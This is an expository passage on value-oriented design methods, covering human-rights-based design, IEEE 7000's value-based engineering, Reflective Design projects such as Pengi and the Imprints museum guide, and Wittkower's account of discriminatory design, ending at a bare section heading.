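Some designers have chosen an ethical theory to suit the project. Aimee van Wynsberghe (2013) used care ethics, which emphasises relationships and responsibilities, for healthcare robots. Mary Cummings (2006) used just war theory for a hypothetical system to control weapons. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (Jacobs, 2020) uses the capability approach, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. These choices make the designers' moral assumptions visible and therefore open to criticism, but they don't show that the assumptions are right.

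Human rights offer a starting point with more public backing. *Designing for human rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) begins with the four values behind the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. It places dignity at the top, supported by freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life, which in turn lead to non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety. Stakeholders then work out what each of these requires in a particular setting.

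"Dignity" is a vague term, so Aizenberg and van den Hoven borrow an account of how people lose it. Others may humiliate them, leaving them helpless or without control over how they are represented, or may use them as an interchangeable means to an end, or may treat their contribution as superfluous. If employees cannot contest a score that software gives them, they have to fit the model's definition of a good employee, whether or not they agree with it. To be free, they therefore need reasons for the score that they can understand and a way to challenge it, and they help decide what counts as an adequate reason.

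In this scheme, stakeholders interpret the rights but cannot vote to remove them, which addresses the problem raised by the housing benefit survey. If no version of a system meets the requirements, Aizenberg and van den Hoven would have the team reject AI for that purpose, much as a regulator would refuse to certify an unsafe bridge.

The Charter's adoption is also a fact about what people agreed to, so citing it does not by itself bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". Aizenberg and van den Hoven choose it as the most widely shared set of principles among EU members and accept that other societies may choose differently. Wide agreement within the EU is a decent reason for a public body in Vienna to use the Charter, but a weaker one for a company selling software worldwide.

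Rights also conflict. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss freedom of expression and hate speech, and leave the balance to deliberation in each context. In another of their examples, a transport company could replace its buses with driverless ones quickly and profitably, or slowly enough for drivers to retrain. Solidarity gives the company a reason to take the drivers' interests seriously, but it does not determine how many years they should get. A list of rights is therefore more useful for ruling out designs than for choosing among those that remain.

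### Relying on procedure, or settling for progress

Another response to the missing theory is to judge a decision by how people reach it, for example through discussion or voting. *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, by Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), proposes a procedural ethics for technology, in which legitimacy depends on how those involved combine values, justify them and turn them into binding choices. Fahri Yetim (2011) had already drawn on discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in open discussion. Because no design team can consult everyone beforehand, Yetim also wanted systems to include tools for users to raise problems after launch.

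A fair procedure gives the losing side a reason to accept the result, which matters a great deal when the designer is a government. But what makes a procedure fair is also a moral question, because someone must decide who takes part and whether a majority may override a right. Appealing to a fair procedure moves the moral premise from the outcome to the rules of discussion, where people may find it easier to agree.

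VSD's founders decline to choose an ethical theory because moral argument is "rife with disagreement", and their motto is "progress, not perfection". Friedman and colleagues explain that a design process can identify shortcomings and improve on them even though perfection is unattainable. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), Friedman repeated the point on a podcast that year. She said that engineers who are not moral philosophers can find the task paralysing, and that the aim was a toolkit they could use quickly to make systems better.

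The motto only partly answers the objection, because calling a change progress requires some standard of better and worse. It does answer the demand for a complete theory, since people can agree that a browser should not silently accept every cookie even if they disagree about why privacy matters. The motto is least convincing when people disagree about the options and the decision is hard to reverse.

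*The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures* (van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues, 2026) discusses government agencies that connect their databases, for instance to detect fraud. The software determines who can see which data and who answers for mistakes. Officials have to decide beforehand whether to automate a process, keep a person in it, or not go ahead. Van de Wal and colleagues argue that VSD is necessary for identifying the values at stake but gives officials no criteria for a binding choice, and they conclude that an additional framework is necessary.

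### How IEEE 7000 turns ethics into requirements

In September 2021, after five years of work, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) released IEEE 7000-2021, a standard that tries to supply part of what is missing. It sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. The information systems researcher Sarah Spiekermann, whose earlier book on ethical IT innovation supplied the standard's initial ideas, has developed a practical version called value-based engineering. Unlike Value Sensitive Design, it requires a team to use several ethical theories.

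The process has three stages. To see how they fit together, suppose a city wants to add an AI assistant to its website to tell residents which benefits they might claim.

During **concept and context exploration**, the team describes how the assistant would work, whom it would affect, and which outside companies it would depend on. If the city rents a language model from a supplier, the team asks how much control the city will have over the model. Residents and benefits officers are direct stakeholders, while a resident's partner, whose income the resident enters, is an indirect one.

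**Value exploration.** The team then examines the system from several ethical perspectives:

- Utilitarianism directs attention to benefits and harms. Families might get money sooner, but a wrong answer could cost them a payment.
- Virtue ethics is about character, so the team considers what long use of the system might do to people. Officers who stop handling difficult cases might lose the habit of careful judgement.
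- Duty ethics asks which principles the system might breach. Nobody should mislead people about what the state owes them.
- A culture-specific perspective brings in local traditions, such as an expectation that residents can speak to an official in person.

The team groups the resulting ideas under the values they concern and ranks the groups. It might put honesty first, then privacy, then human contact.

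Each high-ranking group of values leads to ethical value requirements, which can be technical or organisational. A risk analysis then turns these into system requirements. Value-based engineering uses a threat analysis for low-risk systems and a more detailed impact assessment for high-risk ones.

| Step | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Value | Honesty |
| Ethical value requirement | The assistant must not present a guess as an official decision |
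| Threat | The model invents a rule or relies on one that has expired |
| Technical requirement | Every answer about eligibility links to a current rule; if the software finds none, it passes the question to an officer |
| Organisational requirement | A named department updates the rules whenever the law changes |

As in van de Poel's values hierarchy, each requirement traces back to a value, here honesty. The added threat explains why the requirement has its particular form. The organisation also keeps a register of its values, and its leaders must endorse the priorities in person. One of the method's ten principles is that an organisation should be willing to give up an investment if it cannot resolve the ethical concerns.

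### What happened when trainees used the theories

The most useful evidence covers the middle stage. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2022) had 71 young IT professionals in training apply utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics to three products, one real and two fictitious, early in their design.

The researchers wanted to know what kinds of value the trainees would find. They distinguished intrinsic values such as health, which are good in themselves, from instrumental values such as ease of use, which are good because they lead to something else. A team that writes down only instrumental values may build a product that works smoothly but serves little good purpose. They also looked at whether the trainees' ideas concerned individuals, society, the environment, the economy or the technology itself.

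The trainees found both intrinsic values and values specific to each product. Each theory brought out different issues, which supports using more than one. Even with the theories, the trainees' ideas leaned towards currently fashionable values and towards individuals, and neglected social and environmental issues.

More troublingly, Bednar's doctoral dissertation reports that participants remained optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored critical arguments they had written down themselves. Bednar interprets this as a bias towards innovation. If it also occurs in companies, a team could complete the value exploration conscientiously and then build much the same product as it would have without it. Trainees may take an exercise less seriously than engineers responsible for a real system, but engineers also have deadlines and managers who want a launch.

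The study stops before the ranking and the system requirements, so it cannot show that the whole process works. The evaluators were also close to the method, though they did report unfavorable results. The study is still informative about the standard's central idea.

### Who uses the standard

The International Organization for Standardization adopted IEEE 7000 in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, which made it part of the ordinary systems engineering literature. In July 2024 Austria's national standards body, Austrian Standards, launched a certificate for individuals who can show competence in the method. It covers a person's knowledge and does not certify any product.

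Vienna, the most prominent public adopter, announced in October 2024 that it would use value-based engineering to improve mein.wien, its portal for residents, and aimed for at least one certification against the standard. A training provider, ibis acam, has applied the method to the introduction of business-management software, and a research project has used it to assess cultured meat and seafood. The European Defence Agency recommended the method for the design of all systems in a 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI. Other firms may use it without saying so.

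By 2026 the standard had official recognition and a modest number of known users, many of them with Austrian connections, but adoption does not show that the process changes products. To show that, Vienna would have to publish the portal's requirements before and after the value exploration, along with the features it added or dropped. A stronger test would have two comparable teams build the same software, one with the standard and one without. Nobody appears to have done this for any framework for bringing values into design, probably because it means paying for the same software twice.

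### Can several theories settle a conflict?

Using several theories should reduce the risk of missing something. It can also leave a team with more disagreements than it had at the start. Suppose the city is choosing among three versions of its benefits service:

- **A:** the assistant answers residents directly.
- **B:** the assistant drafts each answer and an officer checks it.
- **C:** officers do all the work.

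The team might rank them like this, though defenders of each theory could dispute the order.

| Perspective | Best | Middle | Worst | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A | B | C | Fast answers help the most families |
| Duty | B | C | A | Unchecked answers may mislead; long waits also fail people |
| Virtue | C | A | B | Approving drafts all day dulls an officer's judgement most |

Two of the three perspectives rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Whichever option the team chooses, a majority of the perspectives rank another option above it.

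A better counting rule will not remove the problem in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved, in work best known for its application to voting, that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions in every case. The rule must produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, order any two options only by how the perspectives rank those two, and prevent any single perspective from always determining the result. Van de Poel, in a chapter summarised by Delft Design for Values, argues that the theorem applies to conflicting values in design and discusses six ways of handling them.

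The team can score the options on a common scale, but it must then state how much weight to give faster payment relative to an officer's judgement. It can also set a minimum for each value and discard any design that falls below it, though several designs may pass, or none. A third approach is to look for a new option, such as having officers write their own answer before they see the assistant's draft, which would protect their judgement but lose some of the time saved.

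Bednar and Spiekermann suggest doing the duty analysis last, to re-examine the values already found and pick out those that deserve the most attention. This would help a team finish its ranking, but it privileges one theory over the others, which a utilitarian could reasonably question. Bednar and Spiekermann also warn that a company may mistake profit, innovation or growth for a moral principle because everyone there already treats it as one.

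Value-based engineering therefore gives teams more guidance than VSD on where to look for values and how to translate them into a specification. When the ethical theories disagree, people still have to choose, and the standard helps mainly by requiring the organisation's leaders to sign off on the priorities.

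## Reflective Design: a museum guide and a one-bit messaging device

Stakeholder surveys and ethical theories are most useful for values that people disagree about, while Reflective Design is mainly a way to find the assumptions that everyone involved accepts.

### Assumptions that designers and users share

Sengers and colleagues draw their argument from critical theory, a tradition that includes Marxism, feminism and the study of race and media. Enlightenment philosophers wanted people to reason for themselves instead of accepting what the Church told them. Later thinkers replied that reasoning for oneself may not be enough, because people reason from assumptions they have absorbed without noticing.

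The same thing happens in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers. Its researchers worked on automating office tasks before some of them pointed out that such software also affects who has power in an office. Others noticed that the field had studied how users think but had largely ignored what they feel. Researchers had left these subjects out unintentionally because their way of framing design problems had no place for them, and at first the omissions were hard to notice.

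Designers and users often absorb the same assumptions, which is a problem for any method that relies on asking people what they value. One such method is participatory design, in which future users help to design a system. In the UTOPIA project, Swedish and Danish researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on a newspaper layout tool, using cheap mock-ups and games about how to organise the work. Such collaboration can reveal where designers and users disagree. But if both assume that good software saves time, neither has a reason to bring it up.

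Sengers and colleagues therefore make critical reflection a goal of design, for users as well as designers. People may well keep an assumption after noticing it, since it may be correct. Reflection can also change how people feel, as well as what they know. For example, someone who has learned about factory farming may feel differently at the meat counter.

Designers have the same blind spots as everyone else, so telling them to reflect will not achieve much. They need techniques, which Sengers and colleagues drew from several sources. From VSD they took the idea of examining values while building a system. Critical design, which Tony Dunne and Fiona Raby developed, uses objects to criticise existing values. It inspired the Dawn Chorus, a proposed bird feeder that would train birds to sing its owner's favourite songs. The proposal is meant to make people think about how humans dominate animals,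 though some will miss the irony.

Bill Gaver's ludic design, which treats people as playful creatures, is gentler. In a Dutch housing project with a reputation for crime, designers installed benches that displayed slogans from elderly residents. Donald Schön contributed the idea of reflecting in the middle of a task, as an architect does when a site turns out not to suit the drawings. The technique that Sengers and colleagues developed furthest came from artificial intelligence.

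### Critical technical practice

Philip Agre, a graduate student at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1980s, thought that AI researchers kept meeting the same technical problems because they took certain ideas about the mind for granted. In the 1997 book *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre wanted to turn the field from "cognition", meaning abstract processes in the head, towards "activity", meaning what people do in the world. The book calls the method critical technical practice. It has four steps:

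1. Identify the core metaphors of a field.
2. Notice what people leave at the margins when they work within those metaphors.
3. Invert the metaphors, so that the margin moves to the centre.
4. Build a technology based on the alternative.

The last step is there partly because Agre found that AI researchers tended to dismiss any criticism that did not come with a working program. But Agre also saw philosophy as part of the work. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) describes his view of AI as a form of "mathematized philosophy" that depends on metaphors with a particular history.

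Agre worked on planning with a fellow student, David Chapman. AI researchers at the time generally explained organised behaviour as the making and following of plans. In a typical robot, one program, the planner, worked out a list of actions, and another, the executive, carried them out. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, call this the plan-as-program view and find four faults in it:

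- The computation becomes intractable as the descriptions of actions become more realistic.
- Other people and events change the world while the robot is acting, so the plan goes out of date.
- An executive with no judgement needs a plan that spells out everything.
- An instruction such as PUT-ON(A,B) assumes that the executive can tell which objects A and B are. This would be easy if every object had a bar code, but it is hard with suitcases at an airport.

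The planning metaphor leaves out most of the noticing and adjusting that people do as they go along. Agre had filled notebooks with examples from daily activities such as washing the dishes. Agre and Chapman inverted the metaphor by putting improvisation at the centre. In their account, people continually decide what to do now, and a plan is at most one of the things they use to decide.

Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, had already presented a program based on this idea. It plays Pengo, a video game in which a penguin moves through a maze of ice cubes and kills bees by kicking cubes at them. Suppose that no cube is in line with a bee, but the penguin could kick one to the right so that it hits another cube and stops directly above the bee. A planner would produce four steps:

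1. Go to the left side of the cube.
2. Kick it to the right.
3. Go to the top of the cube.
4. Kick it down at the bee.

The executive would then have to keep checking that the bee had not wandered off and that no other bee had moved the cubes. Pengi, which has no such list, repeatedly searches the screen for useful arrangements and picks an action to match. If a cube beside the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is in the way, Pengi kicks it. If such a cube is only nearby, Pengi moves the penguin towards it. If no cube is in line but one could be stopped above the bee, Pengi sends the penguin to that cube.

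Pengi may therefore make the same four moves as the planning system, but for different reasons. The executive makes the last kick because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because the cube is now in line with the bee. If the bee has moved, Pengi does something else. Pengi also does not have to match fixed names to objects. A conventional program might label two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35, while Pengi tracks "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which can be a different bee from one minute to the next.

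One critic thought this approach would require a stored response to every possible situation. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered with a smaller program, Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks. With 45 blocks there are 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, possible arrangements. Blockhead handles all of them with a decision circuit of only 152 logic gates and a simulated visual system that tracks a few marked points. If it needs a buried block, it moves whatever is on top to the table without identifying those blocks, so most of the differences between arrangements are irrelevant. Chapman admitted that the problem was trivial and the simulated vision unrealistic.

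Agre and Chapman thought plans were useful, but that people use them much as they use advice from a friend, filling in the gaps from what they can see. They gave three people short directions from Agre's flat to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions mentioned Essex Street, which had no sign near the relevant corner, and left out a fence and a car park on the way. All three managed the route without difficulty.

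Pengi shows that a program can behave purposefully without a plan, at least in a fast game where most of the relevant information is on the screen. It is weaker evidence about how people act. Chapman conceded that it worked only in its own game, did not improve with practice and could not handle some new situations. Chapman also thought such programs were good at getting around in the world but poor at solving problems, which planners were meant to do.

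Pengi shows how hard it is to change a field by building something. Nine years after publication, the Pengi paper was recognised as the most important from its conference. But *Double Binds and Double Blinds* (Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers, 2015) recounts that AI researchers took up its technical ideas without its philosophical criticism, which frustrated Agre. He also came to think that Pengi had kept some of the old assumptions. It viewed the whole maze from above, as conventional programs did, although a creature inside the maze could not. A complete system needs other methods besides the new one, and if its builders borrow them from existing work, the old metaphor may return with them.

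Sengers and colleagues changed Agre's method in three ways when they brought it into HCI. They wanted both users and designers to reflect. They applied the method even when a field was not stuck, since any design leaves something at the margin. And they treated questions about values as a reason to start a project, whereas Agre had mainly used criticism to solve technical problems.

### The museum guide

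Boehner and Sengers worked with their colleague Geri Gay on technology for art museums. Designers of handheld guides usually tried to "optimise" a visit by giving people more information about the art, or by tailoring it to different kinds of visitor. They implicitly thought of a visit as a transfer of information from experts to novices. This left out much of what people do in a museum, such as wandering through the rooms, responding emotionally and being among strangers.

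The team first added a channel to the guides so that visitors could leave comments, but few people used it much. When asked why, many said things like "I don't feel like what I have to say is of value." This is the paper's best evidence for its main argument. Visitors had accepted the same view of their role as the museum's staff and designers, so a survey beforehand might have found little demand for comments, and the team could easily have concluded that visitors were happy to listen.

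Instead, it looked for something visitors already did without thinking of it as a contribution. They expressed an opinion by choosing which works to look at. In the resulting system, Imprints, each visitor who borrowed a guide designed a small personal mark, which stayed with each work they selected to learn about. Other visitors could use the guide to find out who made the work and how, and who else had visited it. One person found a work with only one other mark and wondered if the mark's owner was "a kindred spirit".

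Agre's four steps fit both projects:

| Step | AI planning | Museum guide |
|---|---|---|
| Core metaphor | Acting means carrying out a plan | A visit transfers information from experts to novices |
| What it leaves out | Moment-to-moment improvisation | The presence and responses of other visitors |
| Inversion | Improvisation comes first, and plans sometimes help | Visitors are a source of information too |
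| Technology | Pengi | Imprints |

Other designs were more ambiguous. One used a picture of clouds to represent the collective mood in the museum, and another used birdsong to mark the quieter parts of the gallery.

*Imprints of Place*, a 2005 paper by Boehner and colleagues, used interviews and usage logs to study how people responded to Imprints. Visitors liked the guide despite some usability problems, and used it to express themselves and to notice others. So they were willing to take a more active part when the guide made it easy. It is less clear whether they also began to question the museum's authority, since people can enjoy leaving a mark without thinking about who decides what the museum displays.

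### The Virtual Intimate Object

Kaye led the second project, on couples in long-distance relationships. HCI researchers had traditionally designed for individuals, and researchers in the neighbouring field of computer-supported cooperative work had designed for groups, but neither field had a tradition of designing for couples. Designers also tended to assume that a communication device should become more valuable as more people join the network, which made little sense for a device meant for two people.

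The team interviewed couples and had them sketch devices they would like to use. It then tried to find out whether a device could communicate intimacy by sending a single bit, the smallest unit of information. The resulting Virtual Intimate Object (VIO) was a small circle in the taskbar of a Windows computer. When one partner clicked on their circle, the other's turned bright red. The colour faded quickly at first and then slowly, until the circle became transparent after twelve hours. Another click started the process again. Either partner could move the mouse over their own circle to see how much colour remained on the other's.

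Each click sends the same signal, so the couple have to supply its meaning. A click at three in the morning may mean something different from one at lunchtime, particularly if one partner knows that the other has an exam the next day. Kaye found that people used this kind of knowledge about themselves and their partners to interpret the circle, and that their interpretations changed over time.

Five couples tried the VIO and filled in a logbook every day. The logbook included ordinary requests for improvements, as well as prompts to draw their ideal device or decide what sound it would make. Participants also rated how intimate, embarrassing and enchanting the VIO was on a seven-point scale, then invented two scales of their own. One person added a scale for whether it was "driving us apart" and gave it a four. By choosing that scale, the participant had already expressed a doubt, even though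 survey researchers often read a midpoint score as a lack of opinion.

The logbook also included questions about the study itself. When asked to make up a name for the researchers, participants suggested names such as "Mysterious Watchers" and "Intimacy Dream Team". One person accused the researchers of "creating computer dependency" and marketing it to the public. The researchers hoped the accusation was good-natured and took it as a sign that they had encouraged reflection.

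Server records showed that at least some couples used the VIO heavily, so they apparently found a single bit worth sending. The logbooks contained practical suggestions, such as adjustable sounds and colours. But the pilot was very small, and the daily questions may have made people think about their relationships more than the circle did. The researchers accepted that the logbook had become part of the experience, and wanted to study its effects separately.

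### The principles and strategies

Sengers and colleagues set out six principles based on the two projects and the earlier traditions. Designers should use reflection to discover the limits of their field's practice, as Kaye's team did by designing for couples. They should also examine what they personally bring to a project. Three of the researchers drew on their own long-distance relationships. This gave them insight into the problem, but they also had to consider how their roles as designers and users affected each other.

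A design should help users reflect on their lives and leave them free to doubt the technology or use it for something else. The VIO does this by leaving the meaning of a click open. A device that measured a couple's messages and reported how close the couple was would do the opposite, because it would become the authority on their relationship.

Reflection should also happen during an activity. Museums usually collect information about visitors' choices for curators to study later, but Imprints shows it to visitors while they are still looking at the art. Finally, designers and users should learn from each other. The museum team had expected visitors to welcome the chance to comment, but visitors were reluctant, so the team changed the next design.

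The strategies are more specific:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Leave room for interpretation | A red circle has no fixed meaning |
| Give users licence to participate | Imprints starts from choosing a work, which visitors already do |
| Give users information back as they act | The guide shows which works other people have selected |
| Invite rich feedback | Couples invent their own rating scales |
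| Build technology as a probe | Testing the comment channel reveals how visitors see their role |
| Invert metaphors and cross boundaries | Visitors become a source of information |

Some of these strategies can conflict. An unfamiliar design may make people think, but it can also confuse them or put them off. Sengers and colleagues recommend starting from a familiar practice and changing how it appears, so that people can use what they already know to understand the unfamiliar part. Playfulness can also help, as long as users do not feel mocked.

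### Would VSD have produced the same guide?

Sengers and colleagues write that the museum project would not exist if they had used only participatory design, VSD or critical technical practice. Critical technical practice, Agre's method, starts when a field is stuck, but handheld guides already delivered information reasonably well. With participatory design or VSD, they argue, visitors or curators would first have had to ask for a different experience.

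This is wrong about VSD. The cookie team chose informed consent before testing anything with users, and a VSD team can consider the privacy of people crossing a plaza even if none of them complains. Elsewhere in the same paper, Sengers and colleagues praise VSD for looking beyond what stakeholders want, to the values that may unconsciously shape a design. A VSD team could have started with autonomy or identity, both on the method's list of values, and examined how a museum guide affects them. The museum team learned that visitors had a low opinion of their own views by building a comment channel and then interviewing people who had not used it, which would be an ordinary empirical investigation in VSD.

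A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. VSD emphasises ethics and morality, and curiosity about a stranger's taste in paintings is not obviously a moral matter. A VSD team might have seen the visitors' reluctance as a problem of inclusion and written a more encouraging invitation to comment. VSD has no specific instruction to find the metaphor behind a product and reverse it. That instruction makes a design like Imprints more likely, though Sengers and colleagues admit that ludic design alone might have produced the same result.

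The same four researchers made a more modest case that year in *Critical technical practice as a methodology for values in design* (Boehner, David and colleagues, 2005), which proposes Agre's method as a useful addition to VSD's existing techniques, which are based on ethics. The museum project supports that proposal much better than it supports the claim that VSD would have failed.

### Reflection that nobody asked for

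Sengers and colleagues acknowledge that designers may have to raise issues that initially bore users or make them uncomfortable. A visitor who came to look at paintings might reasonably object to a guide designed to raise such issues. It is also somewhat condescending for a designer to believe that users have not thought about their lives and need a device to get them started.

One reply is that users are not passive. In *Experience as Interpretation* (2004), Sengers, Boehner and colleagues argued that people actively construct their experiences, so designers cannot simply deliver one to them. The 2005 paper similarly warns against treating a user as a "technological dope" who follows cultural norms automatically. This is a good reason for designers to be modest about what they can achieve, but it does not entitle them to choose what other people should think about. Users may still not welcome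 that choice, even if they interpret the design freely.

A better reply is that ordinary designs also influence people without asking them. The conventional museum guide, for example, had encouraged visitors to see themselves as novices. If every guide suggests some role for its user, a designer who ignores the issue has still made a choice. The practical difference between designs is whether users can refuse the influence. Museum visitors could ignore the question about who else had seen a work, and a couple using the messaging device could stop clicking. The case for provocative design is much weaker when people have to use the system, for example to claim a benefit.

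Even an optional design may need other safeguards. Imprints let strangers see which works had attracted a particular mark, and someone with a recognisable mark might not want a colleague to know where they had spent the afternoon. It would be sensible to check a feature like this against the cookie project's five conditions for informed consent, since encouraging reflection does not replace them.

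### How to tell whether it worked

Success is hard to measure when designers want people to interpret a product in their own way. The red circle has no predetermined meaning, so nobody can count how many couples interpret it correctly. Sengers and colleagues admit that designers can use their strategies to come up with many designs but not to tell which is better, and that they still needed methods for recognising a failure. They also accepted that their findings would be somewhat harder to generalise so that they could study people in realistic settings.

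In the VIO pilot, the researchers counted heavy use as success by numerical standards, and scepticism as evidence of reflection. If enthusiasm and criticism both count in a project's favour, it is hard to see what would count against it. Indifference might, but a couple who barely used the circle could still have learned something about their relationship from the logbook.

Later projects tried other forms of evaluation. Sengers, Boehner and Simeon Warner built Affector, a video link between two friends' offices that altered the picture according to sensor readings, so that the friends could communicate their moods. The two users kept diaries, and a third collaborator, acting as an outside evaluator, questioned their interpretations. Khovanskaya and colleagues explain that the aim was to describe how people came to regard the system as a success or failure, instead of scoring it against a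 fixed measure. This approach can be rigorous, but Affector's designers also used and judged it, so readers have to trust them to report disappointment.

Gaver's team brought in more outsiders to evaluate the Local Barometer, a household device that displayed classified advertisements from further away as the wind grew stronger. The team collected views from the household and from commentators such as journalists and documentary filmmakers. It told none of them what the designers had intended, so their interpretations were more independent. But people cannot discuss a designer's aims without knowing them, so this kind of evaluation conflicts with Reflective Design's principle that designers and users should learn from each other.

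Khovanskaya, Sengers and colleagues found related problems in three of their own projects. HCI researchers usually need evidence from users to persuade their peers that a system works, so even those who want to challenge the field often borrow its standard evaluation methods. Using these methods helped the projects succeed as research but sometimes damaged the researchers' relationships with participants. People who join a study to discuss a technology may end up mainly supplying proof that it works.

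Designers can still recognise failure when a design is open to interpretation. The museum team knew the comment channel had failed because few people used it, and the interviews explained why. A team building something like Imprints could decide beforehand to count the design as a failure if visitors ignore the marks, or if they enjoy them but still describe their own views as worthless. It could then interview visitors without deciding in advance what the marks should mean to them.

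## Anti-discrimination design: bandages, forms and cameras

Reflective Design looks for assumptions that designers and users share, while anti-discrimination design deals with assumptions about users that are wrong for some of them. For example, a designer may assume that everyone can see the screen, and notice the assumption only when a blind person complains.

No product suits everybody, so designers need a way to tell which exclusions are discriminatory. Wittkower suggests one, along with a vocabulary for describing such failures and a method for finding them.

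### When does excluding users become discrimination?

Wittkower contrasts two cases. A dress designer makes clothes that few men will want to wear, which is not discrimination in any useful sense. A company accepts job applications only through a website that does not work with screen readers, the programs that read web pages aloud to blind people. Unless the job requires sight, the company is clearly discriminating. Wittkower points to three differences:

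- The website shuts blind people out of the job altogether, which is worse than making it inconvenient to apply.
- Dresses suit one group because most women and men dress differently. No difference between blind and sighted applicants calls for a form that only sighted people can use.
- People can buy similar clothes from another designer, but another employer does not offer the same job.

A designer who makes dresses only for very thin women is an intermediate case. Dresses can be made in other sizes, and if many designers make only small ones, larger women will have less choice. Wittkower still thinks "discriminatory" is probably too strong, because other designers provide reasonable access to clothes, except perhaps for the very largest people. A woman who can find only three plain dresses in her size might disagree that her access is reasonable.

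The adhesive bandage is harder to judge. Until fairly recently, bandages came in a pinkish shade that manufacturers called "flesh colour". A manufacturer could reasonably argue that one colour cannot match every skin, so it makes sense to match the largest group of customers, and that a pink bandage protects a cut on dark skin just as well.

But every brand made the same choice, so dark-skinned people could not buy an inconspicuous bandage anywhere. This disadvantage is small in itself, but Wittkower thinks it matters because dark-skinned customers had already faced much unequal treatment, and because the name implied that their skin was not the colour of flesh. If the manufacturers had chosen dark brown instead, white customers might have found the colour odd, but they would have had no serious complaint, and many would never have guessed that it was meant to match anyone's skin.

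In *Technology and Discrimination*, Wittkower adds that a dark-skinned customer may feel that she is the wrong colour, though she could equally well conclude that the bandage is. Similarly, a large passenger may blame her body for not fitting an airline seat. Privileged people can usually assume that the product is at fault. Wittkower bases this on philosophy and everyday examples, which do not establish how many customers felt this way.

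If Wittkower is right about the bandage, a firm can contribute to discrimination through a choice that would be harmless had its competitors chosen differently. The firm could not discover this by examining its own product. Wittkower gives no complete list of conditions for discrimination and doubts that any abstract theory could settle every borderline case. The threshold is also moral, and a court would apply its own legal definition.

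### Stairs, forms and names

An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is an action that a person perceives an object as making possible. It depends on the user as well as the object. A cat door offers a way out to a cat but not to its owner. Designers had written a great deal about affordances but little about their absence, so Wittkower distinguishes four cases:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
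|---|---|---|
| Non-affordance | The object does not offer the person the action at all | A spoken announcement gives a deaf passenger no information |
| Poor affordance | The person can see what the object is for but has trouble using it | A coffeepot has its spout on the same side as its handle |
| Disaffordance | The design fails to recognise relevant features of some users | A building has only stairs, and a visitor uses a wheelchair |
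| Dysaffordance | The design also makes people misdescribe themselves to gain access | A form requires a non-binary person to choose "male" or "female" |

Non-affordances and poor affordances often do not discriminate. No one can make coffee with a rock, and a badly designed coffeepot is equally awkward for everyone. Disaffordances concern how a design treats different people, and they can be either non-affordances or poor affordances. A web image without a text description is useless to a blind reader, while a pushchair that makes a tall man stoop works for him, but badly.

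A social network that requires legal names can create a dysaffordance. A transgender person whose documents show an old name has to use that name or stay off the network. This barrier may be harder to detect than a flight of stairs, because people who give a false answer appear in the company's records as ordinary users. If the company later trains a model on those records, the training data will include the false answers.

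The definition of a disaffordance depends on the word "relevant". Wittkower wants a public office's desk to count as broken if wheelchair users cannot use it, but not if it fails to accommodate a napping hyena. A full account would probably refer to an object's proper function, roughly the use that leads people to adopt and copy it, but Wittkower does not complete that account. Designers therefore still have to decide whose needs are relevant. A stakeholder analysis from VSD would at least require them to list the groups they considered.

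### Finding the failures before users do

Wittkower's method begins with who is on the design team. The argument for diverse teams comes from standpoint epistemology, a branch of feminist philosophy. It holds that people whom a system disadvantages are often better placed to see how it works, because everyone else can get by without noticing. Wittkower considers it common sense that few, if any, Black developers worked on a face-tracking system that performed badly on dark skin, but this is a guess.

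A diverse team is not enough to prevent discriminatory design, for three reasons. People often absorb the assumptions that disadvantage them, and those who do notice a problem may not feel able to insist on fixing it. No team can include every relevant group, let alone every combination of groups. And relying on diversity gives other designers an excuse. Some cameras repeatedly gave East Asian users false blink warnings, and Wittkower does not think a developer could excuse this by saying they were not Asian.

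Designers should therefore use phenomenological variation, a technique from the philosopher Don Ihde. They start with a particular person using a particular device, then change one feature of the person or the device at a time and note when the interaction stops working. For example, the designer of a photo booth app might imagine a user with darker skin and realize that the software may treat the face as shadow, so it needs a brightness correction. If the imagined user sits in a wheelchair, the camera may cut off the top of the picture or miss them completely. Wittkower expects these systematic changes to reveal more than a general effort to imagine being someone else.

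This technique would miss some problems. Suppose the photo booth asked people to smile by naming foods from a racist stereotype about Black Americans. The camera would work perfectly, and a designer would need to know some history to understand the offence. Other harms are visible only across an organisation. The FBI gave Hispanic agents work that used their Spanish, which seemed sensible for each assignment. But many of these agents ended up translating for white colleagues, who got the leading roles and were more likely to be promoted. In 1988 a judge ruled that the FBI had discriminated against them.

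For such cases, Wittkower recommends a diversity impact assessment, which tracks how a design affects different groups across a whole population and over time. It extends a 1983 proposal for assessing the effects of technology on women. For instance, an assessment of an office calendar might show that deadlines avoid Christian holidays but regularly fall on those of other religions, so some staff miss important work and may seem unreliable.

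Finally, designers should test the product with varied users and make clear that they want to hear about each person's experience. Designers will still miss things, so when a user complains, they should admit that the problem is real and try to fix it. Wittkower finds dismissive replies to complaints more distressing than the original mistakes, because the replies openly tell users that they do not count.

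### Why disability simulations mislead

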